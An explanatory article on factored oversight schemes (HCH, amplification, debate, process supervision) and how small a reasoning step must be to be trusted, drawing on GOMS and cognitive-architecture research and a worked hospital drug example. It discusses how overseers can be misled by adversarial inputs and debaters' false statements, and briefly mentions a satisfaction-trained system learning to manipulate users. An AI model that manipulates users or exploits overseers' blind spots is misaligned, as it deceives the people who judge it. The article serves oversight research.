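# How small a reasoning step must be to be trusted in factored oversight

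## What factored oversight is and how the size of a step can be measured

Factored oversight is a way of checking reasoning that is too long or too hard for anyone to check as a whole. Someone divides the reasoning into smaller steps, and an overseer, either a person or a trusted AI model, answers or judges each step separately. The process starts with a root question. Its decomposition is the division into subquestions, together with the rule for combining their answers. An atomic step is one that the scheme does not divide further, so the overseer answers or checks it as one unit. Granularity is how finely the decomposition divides the reasoning, and so how much work one atomic step contains. AI safety researchers have proposed several such schemes since the mid-2010s, and they disagree about how small an atomic step must be before anyone should trust it.

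Factored oversight divides tasks because some are too big for one person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One person cannot do such a task, or take in enough of it to tell whether an AI system did it well. Waiting for results is slow, since economic growth takes years to show whether a policy was good. Quicker substitute measures can mislead, because a system trained hard to raise users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate the users. People can avoid both problems if they can divide the task into questions that they are able to judge directly.

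CeSIA's textbook chapter *Task Decomposition* illustrates the method with the task of summarising a book. The book is split into chapters, the chapters into pages and the pages into paragraphs, until each task is "simple enough to solve directly". This stop rule, or criterion for ending a decomposition, is vague, because a short paragraph is not necessarily easy to summarise well.

### Four schemes

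HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in which a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they too had the machine. The person is in effect consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on down a tree. HCH defines what a careful person would conclude with a great deal of help, though nobody can build it. The atomic step is whatever question a copy answers without consulting anyone else, and the definition sets no limit on its size. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research non-profit Ought, describes a similar tree in which each person has 15 minutes and a computer, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies who have 15 minutes each. Two levels of delegation add 10,100 copies and about 2,500 hours of thought, with no one thinking for more than 15 minutes.

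Iterated amplification and distillation is a way of training a real model on such a tree. In amplification, a human expert breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. In distillation, the model learns to give the combined answer directly, without the tree. OpenAI describes the next round as a move to slightly larger tasks, which people break into pieces that the model can already handle. The atomic step therefore grows during training, because a question that needed dividing in one round is a single step in the next. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues ended the tree with "primitive questions", which were answered correctly at once. One task gave the model a shuffle of up to 64 items and asked where an item would land after as many as 63 repetitions. The primitive question was where it would land after one.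 These were toy problems, and a hand-written program, rather than a person, divided the questions. The team said the results do not show whether people can divide real questions.

Debate examines only one branch of the tree. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a version in which two AI models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose one model states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the other disagrees. The first must then give a count for each half of the range, and the second picks the half it disputes. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test. That last disputed claim is the atomic step. The debate continues, even if the judge already feels sure, until one side sees nothing further that would change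 the judge's mind and resigns. In an example about holidays, the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, then learns that a passport will not arrive in time, then learns of an express passport service, and may feel sure at every stage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker language models in the judge's role showed no comparable gain in most settings.

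In step-by-step supervision, also known as process supervision, a language model writes out a chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer, and an overseer then marks each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 such marks on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. Each step was a line of text. In one solution, a line turns x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 into 5x = 2(3x − 7), and the next line multiplies out the bracket. The team had trained the model to put each step on its own line so that solutions would be easy to divide, so the model's layout largely determined the size of a step. The labelling instructions also limited that size. A step was acceptable only if labellers could easily verify its computations, so a correct line could be marked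 negative for doing too much at once.

A second model, trained on these marks to score new solutions, picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems and beat a model trained only on final answers. In mathematics, training such a model may no longer require human marks. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model that was trained only on whether outcomes were correct and averages 85.2 out of 100 on *ProcessBench*, a test of finding the wrong step in a piece of reasoning.

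### A hospital's choice between two drugs

Consider an invented case. A hospital asks whether to replace drug A with drug B, and a committee divides the question into ten atomic steps:

- Should the hospital replace drug A with drug B?
  - Does drug B work better for our patients?
    - Step 1: How many patients in the trial died within a year on each drug?
    - Step 2: Was the trial well designed?
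    - Step 3: Are the trial's patients similar enough to ours?
  - Is drug B safe enough?
    - Step 4: How often did each drug cause serious side effects?
    - Step 5: Does drug B interact badly with other drugs our patients take?
  - What would the change cost?
    - Step 6: What is the price of a course of each drug?
    - Step 7: How many of our patients need the drug each year?
    - Step 8: What is the yearly difference in cost?
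    - Step 9: What would the changeover cost in training and wasted stock?
  - Step 10: Given all these answers, is the change worth making?

Step 10 is the combining rule. Christiano and colleagues similarly divided a comparison of two public transit designs into usefulness, cost and risks, and remarked that combining the answers takes value judgments as well as facts.

Suppose that in the trial 12 of every 100 patients died within a year on drug A and 9 of every 100 on drug B, and that the committee finds no fault with the trial's design and no difference in safety. A course of drug B costs €450, which is €50 more than drug A, and the hospital treats 600 patients a year, so switching would add €30,000 to the yearly bill, plus a one-time cost of €20,000. If the trial's result carries over to this hospital, drug B would prevent about 18 deaths a year, and the committee will want to switch.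 But the trial's patients were 61 years old on average and none had kidney disease, while the hospital's patients are 74 on average and a quarter of them have it.

In a tree of consulted copies, a different person would work on each line. In a debate, the two sides might agree on nine steps and dispute step 3, so the judge would never need to look at the prices.

### Four measures of size

The most obvious measure of a step's size is the time it takes. Ought's 15-minute limit is an example, and it is easy to enforce. But the time a step takes depends on the overseer, since a pharmacist may settle a point about kidney disease in two minutes, while someone else might need a day.

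Size can also mean the amount of information the overseer reads. Irving and colleagues tested debate using a small image classifier as the judge, which saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one honest and one committed in advance to a false answer, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The judge saw six pixels in both conditions, so an overseer's performance depends a good deal on who selects what it reads, not only on how much it reads.

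A finer measure counts elementary operations, the mental or physical acts that a model of human performance treats as indivisible, such as looking up a number or comparing two numbers. In the shuffling task the count is exact, because 63 repetitions take 63 look-ups however the tree arranges them. For human judgment the count depends on a list of what qualifies as one operation, and that list is itself hard to draw up.

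All three measures describe the work inside the step, while the remaining one, the step's effect on the root answer, describes its place in the argument. We can find this effect by changing the step's answer, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the root answer changes. The effect depends heavily on the rule for combining answers. Ought (2020) ran an experiment in which people judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time, and an argument failed if the judges thought any single step likely to be invalid. Under this weakest-link rule, every step can overturn the result. In the hospital's tree, a single wrong step is less likely to do so, and steps differ widely in their effect, as some plausible figures show.

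| Step | Time | Information read | Elementary operations | Effect on the root answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: similar patients | 3 minutes | two short tables | about ten | decides it |
| Step 8: yearly cost difference | 1 minute | three numbers | two | none, unless the error is very large |
| Step 9: changeover cost | 2 days | stock and staffing records | hundreds | none, unless the error is very large |

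Step 3 is small by every measure of work. The overseer reads two tables, compares ages and kidney disease, and writes "yes" or "no". If the answer is "yes", the hospital changes drugs, expecting to prevent 18 deaths a year; otherwise it keeps drug A, because it has little evidence that drug B would help its own patients. A committee that divided its longest steps first would spend its time on the stock records in step 9, which take a hundred times the effort and do not affect the decision.

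The effect of a step also depends on the answers to other steps. If the trial had found no difference in deaths, drug B would have cost more with no known advantage, and the answer to step 3 would not have mattered. This makes effect awkward to use as a stop rule, because whoever draws up the tree has to guess each step's effect before the answers are known.

### What it means to trust a step

Calling a step trustworthy can mean that overseers usually answer it correctly. Measuring how often they do requires questions with known answers. Lightman and colleagues gave would-be labellers 30 such questions and admitted those who agreed with the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time. Their scoring model used the same sense of trust. It gave each step a probability of being correct and multiplied the probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%. In the hospital's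 tree, finding the price of a course of each drug is a step that people will nearly always get right.

It can also mean that someone would notice a wrong answer. Debate depends on this, and Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater may often make false statements and still do little damage, because the opponent will expose them. The claim presumably holds only if the opponent or overseer is strong enough. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models chains of overseers in which the system at the end is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. A chess player with that advantage would expect to take about 91% of the points. In the paper's numerical examples with this gap, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time.

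A mistake can also go unnoticed because the rules give the critic no way to point it out. In Ought's film-review experiment, 9 of the 49 arguments passed despite having false conclusions, under the scoring rule the team used to study its errors. In 8 of the 9, the judges overlooked that key evidence was missing. Critics could reply only with quotations from the review, and it is hard to show with a quotation that something is missing.

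The most demanding meaning is that the step hides no consequential judgment, which is a choice that competent judges could make differently and that changes the root answer. Step 3 fails here, even if it passes the other two tests. One doctor may reason that drug B acts on the heart in the same way at any age, and answer "yes". Another may reason that failing kidneys clear the drug too slowly, and answer "no". Neither has misread a table, so a critic looking for errors of fact will find none. If eight doctors in ten say "yes", the step will also pass a test of agreement. The doctors had to choose what counts as "enough", but a committee that sees only the "yes" will not know that anyone made that choice. Step 10 contains a judgment at least as large, but the committee can see it and argue about it.

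Answers to how small a step must be differ partly in which of these meanings they try to satisfy. One, borrowed from psychology, stops dividing a task at the smallest act included in a model of the mind. Another, low-bandwidth oversight, limits what the overseer may read so tightly that testers can try every possible input in advance. A more permissive answer allows any step that one careful person can judge in 15 minutes to a day. The p × c criterion, which comes from the analysis of human jobs and was not designed for AI, stops dividing when the probability of failure times the cost of failure is acceptable. Some researchers doubt that any size is small enough, because an argument can be wrong even when nobody can say which step fails.

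## Whether the mind has a natural smallest step

If human thought consisted of a fixed set of small acts, factored oversight could divide reasoning until each step was one of those acts, and stop there. Psychologists have looked for such acts since the 1950s, with more success than one might expect. They wanted to explain how people solve problems and predict how long office work takes, not to check reasoning, so applying their results to oversight always requires inference.

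### Elementary processes and the mind's clock

In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a person as a system that works on symbols through elementary information processes, such as reading a symbol or comparing it with another. On this view, a long train of thought is a sequence of these processes, much as a computation is a sequence of simple instructions. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson later measured the effort of choosing between options by counting processes from a short list, which includes reading a value, comparing two values, adding and multiplying.

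Suppose the hospital committee compares drug A with drug B on deaths, side effects and cost. One thorough method is to give each consideration a weight. For each drug, the committee reads three weights and three values, multiplies them in pairs and adds up the results, which takes six readings, three multiplications and two additions. Doing this for both drugs and comparing the totals takes 23 elementary processes. A quicker method is to find the consideration with the largest weight and pick the drug that does better on it, which takes five readings and three comparisons, or eight processes. Payne and his colleagues found that such counts predict fairly well how long people take to choose, and that shortcuts often do nearly as well as the thorough method with much less effort.

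Newell also sorted human action into bands by how long it takes. In the biological band, neural circuits work in about a hundredth of a second. The cognitive band runs from about a tenth of a second, the time of a single deliberate act, to about ten seconds, the time of a small task such as correcting a word. The rational band covers minutes and hours, and the social band covers days and longer. The machinery of the mind largely determines what a person does in the cognitive band, but over minutes and hours the person's goals and knowledge explain more. A natural smallest step, if there is one, should therefore lie near the bottom of the cognitive band.

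Two computer models of the mind assign a duration to its smallest step. In ACT-R, which John Anderson and his colleagues developed, knowing how to do something means having a set of if–then rules. On each cycle, the program matches its rules against its current goal and whatever it has just perceived or remembered, then picks only one rule and carries it out. Each cycle represents about 50 milliseconds of human time.

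Soar, by John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, has a similar cycle, and its developers now usually assign it a similar time. Some rules propose next acts, other rules rank the proposals, and the program selects one and applies it. If the rules propose nothing, or propose two acts and give no reason to prefer either, Soar reaches an impasse. It then sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse and works on it with the same cycle, perhaps by simulating each act. When it finds an answer, it stores a new rule that leads straight from the situation to the result, so it does not meet the same impasse again.

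The best case for a natural unit rests on these programs. Two groups with different theories settled on much the same cycle, which is supposed to be the same for a clerk and a surgeon. The models also run as programs, so they get stuck if the theorist has left out a necessary step.

The immediate problem for an overseer is the number of cycles. Judging whether the trial's patients are similar enough, step 3 of the hospital's tree, takes about three minutes, or 3,600 cycles of 50 milliseconds. One of Ought's 15-minute turns would contain 18,000. No committee could write these cycles down, and the person doing the thinking could not report them.

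### GOMS and the Keystroke-Level Model

In the 1970s Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Newell, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, modelled how a skilled person edits text. *Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems* (Card, 1978) describes the model. They called it GOMS, for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. A goal is a state the user wants to reach, such as a corrected word. An operator is an elementary act of movement, perception or thought. A method is a learned sequence of operators and subgoals that reaches a goal, and a selection rule picks a method when the user knows several.

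In the editor Card studied, a user had to reach the line with the mistake before changing anything. The user could step down line by line or search for a piece of text. For one user, the rule "step if the line is fewer than five lines away, otherwise search" correctly predicted 60 of 66 choices.

The Keystroke-Level Model is the simplest member of the GOMS family. The analyst lists every act in a task, looks up a standard time for each and adds up the times. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, recommends these values:

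- K, pressing a key: 0.28 seconds for a typical computer user
- P, pointing with a mouse: 1.1 seconds
- B, pressing or releasing the mouse button: 0.1 seconds
- H, moving a hand between mouse and keyboard: 0.4 seconds
- M, a moment of routine thought: 1.2 seconds

Another operator covers time spent waiting for the computer. M covers acts such as remembering a file name or finding something on the screen. Olson and Olson (1990), in *The Growth of Cognitive Modeling in Human-Computer Interaction Since GOMS*, give the earlier value of 1.35 seconds for M and add that researchers often interpret M as the time it takes to fetch the next chunk of information from long-term memory.

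One of Kieras's examples is deleting a file on a Macintosh by dragging its icon to a picture of a trash can. He analyzes the task separately for a new user and an experienced one.

| Act | Operator | New user (seconds) | Experienced user (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to delete the file | M | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Find the file's icon | M | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Point to the icon | P | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Press the mouse button | B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
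| Check that the icon is highlighted | M | 1.2 | – |
| Find the trash can | M | 1.2 | – |
| Drag the icon to the trash can | P | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Check that the trash can is highlighted | M | 1.2 | – |
| Release the mouse button | B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Check that the trash can is bulging | M | 1.2 | – |
| Find the original window | M | 1.2 | – |
| Point to the window | P | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | | 11.9 | 5.9 |

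Kieras prints 12.6 seconds for the new user, but the listed times add up to 11.9. With M at 1.35 seconds, the totals would be about 13.0 and 6.2. Both users make the same movements, which take 3.5 seconds, so the new user is slower only because of five extra moments of thought.

The model is accurate for something so simple. Baecker's 1997 lecture notes, *Models of Routine Cognitive Skills in Interactive Computer Usage (e.g., Text Editing)*, summarise Card, Moran and Newell's tests of it on 11 computer systems and 14 tasks. The typical error was 21–22% of the average time. It rose to 34% when the researchers gave every operator the same duration, and to 49% when they counted only keystrokes and waiting time. The model is therefore much less accurate when it leaves out thinking, even though nobody can observe an M directly.

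### The same editing work at several grain sizes

If the mind has a natural unit, a model built from that unit should predict behaviour better than one built from larger or smaller units. Card tested this by modelling the same work at four levels of detail.

Users at Xerox made 73 corrections marked on an 11-page memo. Two cameras filmed them, and the computer recorded the time of every keystroke. Card analysed one user closely, a secretary who typed 103 words a minute and had about two years' experience with the editor. He set aside the first three corrections as a warm-up and another 25 because they contained mistakes, which left 45. He used 26 of these to estimate how long each operator takes and 19 to test the predictions.

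The coarsest model had a single operator, "make one correction", which took about 11 seconds. Card called this the 16-second level because his levels increased roughly in powers of two. At about 4 seconds, the operators were the stages of a correction: get the next task, find the line, change the text, check the result. At about 2 seconds, an operator was typing one command or part of one. At about half a second, the operators were looking, moving a hand, typing a short burst, and mental acts such as comparing or choosing. Some levels had several versions, which distinguished more or fewer kinds of operator, so there were nine main models.

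When Card gave the models the sequence of acts that the secretary had actually performed, the finer models were more accurate. The typical error in the predicted time for one correction fell from about 40% with the coarsest model to about 20% with the finest. When the models also had to predict the sequence, the error was about 30% at nearly every grain, because the finer models had more to get wrong. They had to predict when the secretary would glance back at the memo, and Card could find no rule for that. The correlation between the predicted and actual frequencies of the operators was above 0.99 for models that did not need to predict the extra glances. For models that did, correlations for the frequencies and order of operators ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

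The smallest operators were also the hardest to define precisely. The time for a single mental act at the finest grain varied by 88% around its average, compared with about 30% for a whole correction. Of the 581 acts in the detailed record, 71 were brief pauses that matched none of the finest model's mental operators. Card concluded that "No really preferred level of description was found", and suggested that this was partly because people organise their behaviour at all of these levels at once.

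This is evidence against a single natural grain, though one should not lean on it too hard. It comes from one person making small corrections of much the same difficulty, and Card himself noted that there was too little variety for the finer models to show what they could do. The situation also differs from oversight in a way that favours finer division. An overseer usually checks reasoning that somebody has already written out, so the sequence of steps is known, and with a known sequence the finer models did better. (Part of that gain may be an artefact, because those figures came from the same corrections that Card used to estimate the operators' times.)

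In another study, finer grain clearly helped. The American telephone company NYNEX was considering new workstations for operators who handled collect and calling-card calls. A quick calculation suggested that the new machines would cut the time per call by almost 20%, because they needed fewer keystrokes and filled the screen faster. *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) compared the machines using GOMS models at several grains.

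With operators as large as "listen to the customer" and "read the screen", the two workstations had exactly the same steps, so the model could not show a difference between them. It also ran the steps one at a time, whereas telephone operators listen, type and read simultaneously, so it predicted 17.85 seconds for a sample call that took 13. The researchers then split each activity into acts of perceiving, thinking and moving, and let these overlap. The finer model predicted that the new workstation would be 0.63 seconds slower per call. In a four-month field trial, it was 0.65 seconds slower once performance had settled after the first month. The difference would have cost NYNEX almost $2 million a year.

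Only some of that improvement came from the finer grain, and some came from allowing acts to overlap. But the study does show that a grain is too coarse when the alternatives look identical at that grain. The hospital's step 3 is too coarse in this sense, because a doctor who answers "yes" and one who answers "no" appear to take the same single step, even though their reasoning diverges somewhere inside it.

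### Who decides what counts as one step

The experiments used operators that somebody had already chosen. In *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability Evaluation using NGOMSL* (1996), Kieras defines an operator as "an action that we choose not to analyze into finer detail". An analyst studying a mail program treats logging into a computer as one operator, while an analyst studying the login screen treats it as a whole procedure. On this definition, the smallest step reflects the analyst's purpose, and only indirectly the user's mind.

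Analysts with the same purpose also don't always agree. Kieras imagines two of them counting how often a user has to stop and think before setting a tab in a document. One says three times and the other five, and nothing in the interface favors either count. At 1.2 seconds for each M, their estimates differ by 2.4 seconds, which is longer than most of the physical acts in the model. Kieras also suggests that users of one word processor think of moving text as cutting and then pasting, while users of another think of it as a single move, because each program's commands encourage them to.

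A defender of the natural unit can answer that the analyst's choices are only a convenience, and that beneath them the mind still has a cycle that nobody chose. Kieras's notation does have some built-in mental operators, such as recalling an item or making a simple yes-or-no decision. These correspond to basic mechanisms of the mind in the theory behind the notation, and the analyst may not divide them. But they cover only the simple acts that steer a routine. For anything harder, the analyst has to invent a placeholder operator, a single named step that stands for a complex mental process, such as Kieras's "Make up your mind". The theory therefore has no fixed unit for the steps that most worry an overseer.

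The 50-millisecond cycle has a related weakness. It fixes how long a step lasts but not how much the step contains, which changes with practice. Psychologists call a group of items that a person handles as one unit a chunk, and the forming of such units chunking. Soar's stored solutions to past impasses are one version of chunking. Anderson's version, knowledge compilation, merges rules that regularly act one after another and builds into them facts that the learner used to recall from memory. After enough practice, a single rule does what once took a chain of rules and several acts of recall. The cycle lasts as long as before, but an observer who wants to know why the person acted has far fewer intermediate results to look at.

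In Kieras's account, only sequences that stay the same and come up often become chunks. He always tidied his e-mail with the command "justify /file left 1 65", and in time he could type it as one chunk. When he wanted to tidy only part of a file, he had to enter different line numbers each time, so that command never became a chunk.

Reasoning can change in the same way. Card describes an experiment by Simon and Stephen Reed with a puzzle in which five missionaries and five cannibals have to cross a river. People at first searched for a way across, mostly using a strategy that did not work well, and later switched to a better one. When they tried the puzzle again, they switched sooner. Card expected that after several more attempts they would stop searching and carry out a solution they knew. If so, no fixed division into steps describes both a beginner, who has to search for a solution,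 and a practiced person, who already knows one.

It matters for oversight which steps practice removes. In the file-deletion table, the experienced user saves five moments of thought, three of them checks. One check becomes part of the chunk "select and drag", another happens while the hand is moving, and the user drops the third because it seems redundant. Kieras remarks that experienced users who skip such checks sometimes make errors as a result.

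Experts also say less about what they are doing. Card found that inexperienced users who talked while they worked kept stating their goals, with remarks such as "Now I want to substitute '30' for '39'", while the skilled secretary made no such remarks. A pharmacist who glances at the two tables in step 3 and says "not similar enough" may be like the secretary. She may be right, and more reliable than anyone else on the committee. But if years of practice have merged her reasoning about age, kidneys and dose into one act of recognition, any separate steps she gives when asked will be a reconstruction, which may be inaccurate.

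### Timing a step and judging whether it is right

Even a perfect list of elementary acts would leave a bigger gap, because researchers tested these models mainly on how well they predict time and sequence. In an example from Olson and Olson, a user enters a spreadsheet formula that adds up a column of cells. It takes eight Ms and 26 keystrokes:

8 × 1.35 + 26 × 0.28 = 18.08 seconds

If the user adds up the wrong column by pointing to cells just as far away, the formula also gives 18.08 seconds. The model counts the decision about which cells to add as a pause of ordinary length and does not measure whether the decision was good.

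Its creators acknowledged this. Olson and Olson list the model's limits, drawing largely on Card, Moran and Newell's own account, and note that it covers only skilled users and assumes they make no errors. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues also objected that such models describe idealised performance. Errors were common in practice. The 25 corrections that Card set aside were more than a third of the secretary's work, and on average her mistakes nearly doubled the time those corrections took. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing models of smooth performance, but an overseer would want to start with them.

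Errors in text editing are mostly easy to recognise, because the correct result is marked in red on the page. Card describes the editing methods as almost certain to succeed, and contrasts them with problem solving, in which a person has to search for a method that may fail. Kieras likewise restricts the mental operator M to routine thinking and excludes long or creative thought, which many steps in a hard argument require.

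A count of elementary operations can leave out most of the work in a step. The hospital's step 3 has ten or so operations, which would take about 12 seconds at 1.2 seconds each, but the step takes three minutes. The doctor presumably spends the rest of that time deciding what "similar enough" means for a drug of this sort, and no standard list contains an operation for that. The count of 23 processes in the thorough comparison of two drugs also leaves out a judgment. It includes the committee "reading" the weights for deaths, side effects and cost, as if from a printed table, but not the consequential decision, made earlier, about what those weights should be.

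### What an overseer can take from these models

The most direct use is in planning. Someone who wants overseers to check 10,000 routine steps can list the acts in a typical step and estimate the hours. Card's models were wrong by about 30% for one correction, but he calculated that they would be wrong by only about 4% for the whole memo, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The forecast will be less accurate for steps that require thought. Wrong answers in different steps, unlike errors in the time estimates, do not usually cancel out.

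Kieras's advice about M also carries over fairly well. Since nobody can be sure how many moments of thought a task contains, he tells analysts to apply the same rules to every design they compare, to do the calculation for both a new user and an experienced one, and to distrust the model if the two results lead to different decisions. A committee could test a doubtful step in a similar way, by having an expert answer step 3 whole and a careful beginner answer it in pieces: how the body clears drug B, how many of the hospital's patients have weak kidneys, and how much of the drug would build up in them. If the two disagree, the step was too large to accept on the expert's word, no matter how many seconds it took. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may share an assumption.

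Soar suggests where to divide the reasoning. A person who has a practised and well-tested method for a step, such as looking up the price of a course of each drug, can reasonably treat it as one unit. When the person does not know what to do next, or sees two options and no reason to prefer either, there is an impasse, and the subgoal it creates is a natural subquestion. This rule would put the divisions at the points of difficulty instead of spacing them evenly. It would also give different people different trees, as it should if a single step for an expert takes a beginner several.

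The rule depends on people noticing when they reach an impasse, but a person acting on a confident habit doesn't reach one. If the doctor says "yes" to step 3 because heart drugs have always worked the same way in her older patients, she feels no hesitation. The step seems to her as small as it can be, so she would see no reason to divide it, even if she is wrong about this drug.

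## Steps small enough to be tested exhaustively

A doctor who is confidently wrong gives no sign that her step should be divided further. Paul Christiano, who helped devise both amplification and debate, proposed a rule that doesn't depend on her noticing her mistake. She should be a low-bandwidth overseer, who reads only inputs small enough for others to test in advance, rather than a high-bandwidth overseer, who may read freely for a fixed time.

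### Christiano's requirement

Besides ordinary mistakes, Christiano worried about inputs that make a person judge badly, such as a trick, a threat or an argument that is far more persuasive than it deserves to be. Adding more people helps with failures that happen by chance. If each overseer goes wrong on one random day in a million, a large group will rarely contain two who go wrong on the same day. But ten people with the same weakness who read the same misleading argument will all be misled, and an AI system that learns to imitate them will probably pick up the weakness too. Christiano used the term "security amplification" for the problem of building a group that is harder to mislead than any of its members.

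His solution needs some measure of how complex a question is. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest input that makes an overseer judge badly, and k⁰ the complexity at which division stops because the questions are too simple to break down further. The requirement is then

k⁰ < kᴬ

If this assumption holds, the group can divide any input of complexity kᴬ or more until every piece is below kᴬ, so no overseer reads a harmful one. Misleading the group therefore takes a more complex input than misleading one person. A group made of such groups should be even harder to mislead, and Christiano hoped to repeat this until no harmful input was simple enough for anyone to find.

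To define complexity, he imagined asking a well-meaning person to pick a question at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that the person comes up with question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, so a question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. Half the time, the person thinks of a larger question and then picks a random subquestion that arises in answering it. Christiano offered this definition as a start and was sure that a better one existed.

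The indirect route is what makes subquestions simpler than their parents. Suppose that answering a larger question involves N subquestions. The person reaches a given subquestion Q′ through a particular parent Qᵢ with probability ½ × µ(Qᵢ) × 1/N. Adding this up over every parent that could lead to Q′ gives

µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) is larger than µ(Q). The formula guarantees this when Q has less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all possible parents. With N = 16 subquestions per question, that fraction is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵. Someone who sees only the subquestion must therefore have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent, so the subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about it.

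Suppose a parent question has a complexity of 40 bits. If 64 equally likely parents could lead to the same subquestion, the subquestion's complexity is at most 39 bits. With 32 possible parents the limit is 40 bits, so the subquestion may be no simpler than its parent, and with eight the limit is 42 bits.

One of Christiano's examples is asking when some event happened. Someone could ask this to decide whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, so the question reveals little about its parent. Step 3 of the hospital's tree reveals much more, because anyone who reads "Are the patients in drug B's trial similar enough to ours?" can guess what the committee is trying to decide. "Is 13 years a large difference between two average ages?" would reveal very little, because thousands of questions could lead to it. But it omits the drug,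 and whether 13 years is a large difference depends on the drug.

### How many questions people can test

The scheme also needs evidence that every question below k⁰ is safe. Christiano estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people about 2 million. He suspected that people looking for harmful inputs would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. On those figures, a year's work by ten people is equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. He concluded that testing 100 million was feasible. He would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) and quite unsafe with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but he did not know where in between harmful inputs would start to appear.

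A limit of 27 bits allows at most 134 million possible questions, because each has a probability of at least 1 in 134 million and the probabilities cannot add up to more than one. If each question took 30 seconds, 500 people could try 100 million in a year. A computer that tried a billion questions every second would need about 30 trillion years to try 10³⁰.

Testing every question on the list gives much stronger evidence than testing a sample. If 100 million random questions turn up nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful answers is probably below 3 in 100 million, but an adversary doesn't choose questions at random. Either way, testers can only find failures they recognise, so if they share the doctor's habits, they will mark her "yes" as correct.

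Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, worked out roughly how much an overseer could read at each limit:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

The figures for typical English are higher than those for arbitrary words because much of ordinary text is predictable. They may be too high, since fitting ten words in 27 bits assumes 2.7 bits per word, while a common estimate of about one bit per letter would allow only about five words. The two short tables in step 3 would not fit within the lower limit under any of these estimates.

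Saunders also pointed out that if an overseer can only ever receive one of a fixed list of inputs, someone could record her answer to each and replace her with the resulting lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookups in this table could do some task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. The intelligence of the whole system has to come from the way the lookups are arranged, because no overseer ever sees the larger problem.

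Christiano accepted this, and thought a small table like this might serve as a "core" for reasoning, just as a few simple logic gates are enough to build any computer. Such a core surely exists if people can reason about anything, because it could include every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. Finding a small one is hard. He estimated about a 50% chance that amplification, if it worked, would use a core people explicitly understood rather than a messier one learned from humans. Saunders remarked that in the low-bandwidth version, humans would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that instead of learning to reason from humans.

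### Meta-execution on a four-word claim

Meta-execution is Christiano's method for answering a question that no single overseer reads in full. The overseers exchange messages, which are short texts that can contain pointers to other messages or overseers. An overseer sees each pointer as a label, such as [red], but not what it stands for. She can open a pointer, ask a new overseer a question, or reply and finish. Nobody can alter a message, so an overseer needn't know who else is using it. Each action uses part of a budget, and an overseer who runs out has to reply at once, even if only to ask for more.

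Suppose the hospital's system has to decide whether the sentence "Drug B is unsafe" is a reason not to prescribe something. The overseers might proceed as follows:

| Overseer | What she reads | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Is the sentence with words [red] a reason not to prescribe something?" | Leaves [red] closed and has new overseers read one item each |
| 2 | "Drug B" | Replies that it is a name |
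| 3 | "is" | Replies that it links a thing to a description |
| 4 | "unsafe" | Replies that it is a description |
| 5 | "A name [blue], a link and a description [green]" | Builds the message "the claim that [blue] has the property [green]" |
| 6 | "Is having the property [green] a reason not to prescribe something?" | Opens [green], reads "unsafe" and replies "yes" |

Overseer 1 then passes on the answer "yes, in the case of [blue]", although no overseer has read the whole sentence. Overseer 5 worked out the grammar without learning what the sentence is about, and overseer 6 judged the property without learning which drug has it. If the system has to write out its answer, overseers can extract the text one character at a time by asking yes-or-no questions.

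In practice the division would be less extreme at first. Christiano imagined applying the method in rounds, so that one round divides a thousand-word message into sentences and a later round divides those sentences into words.

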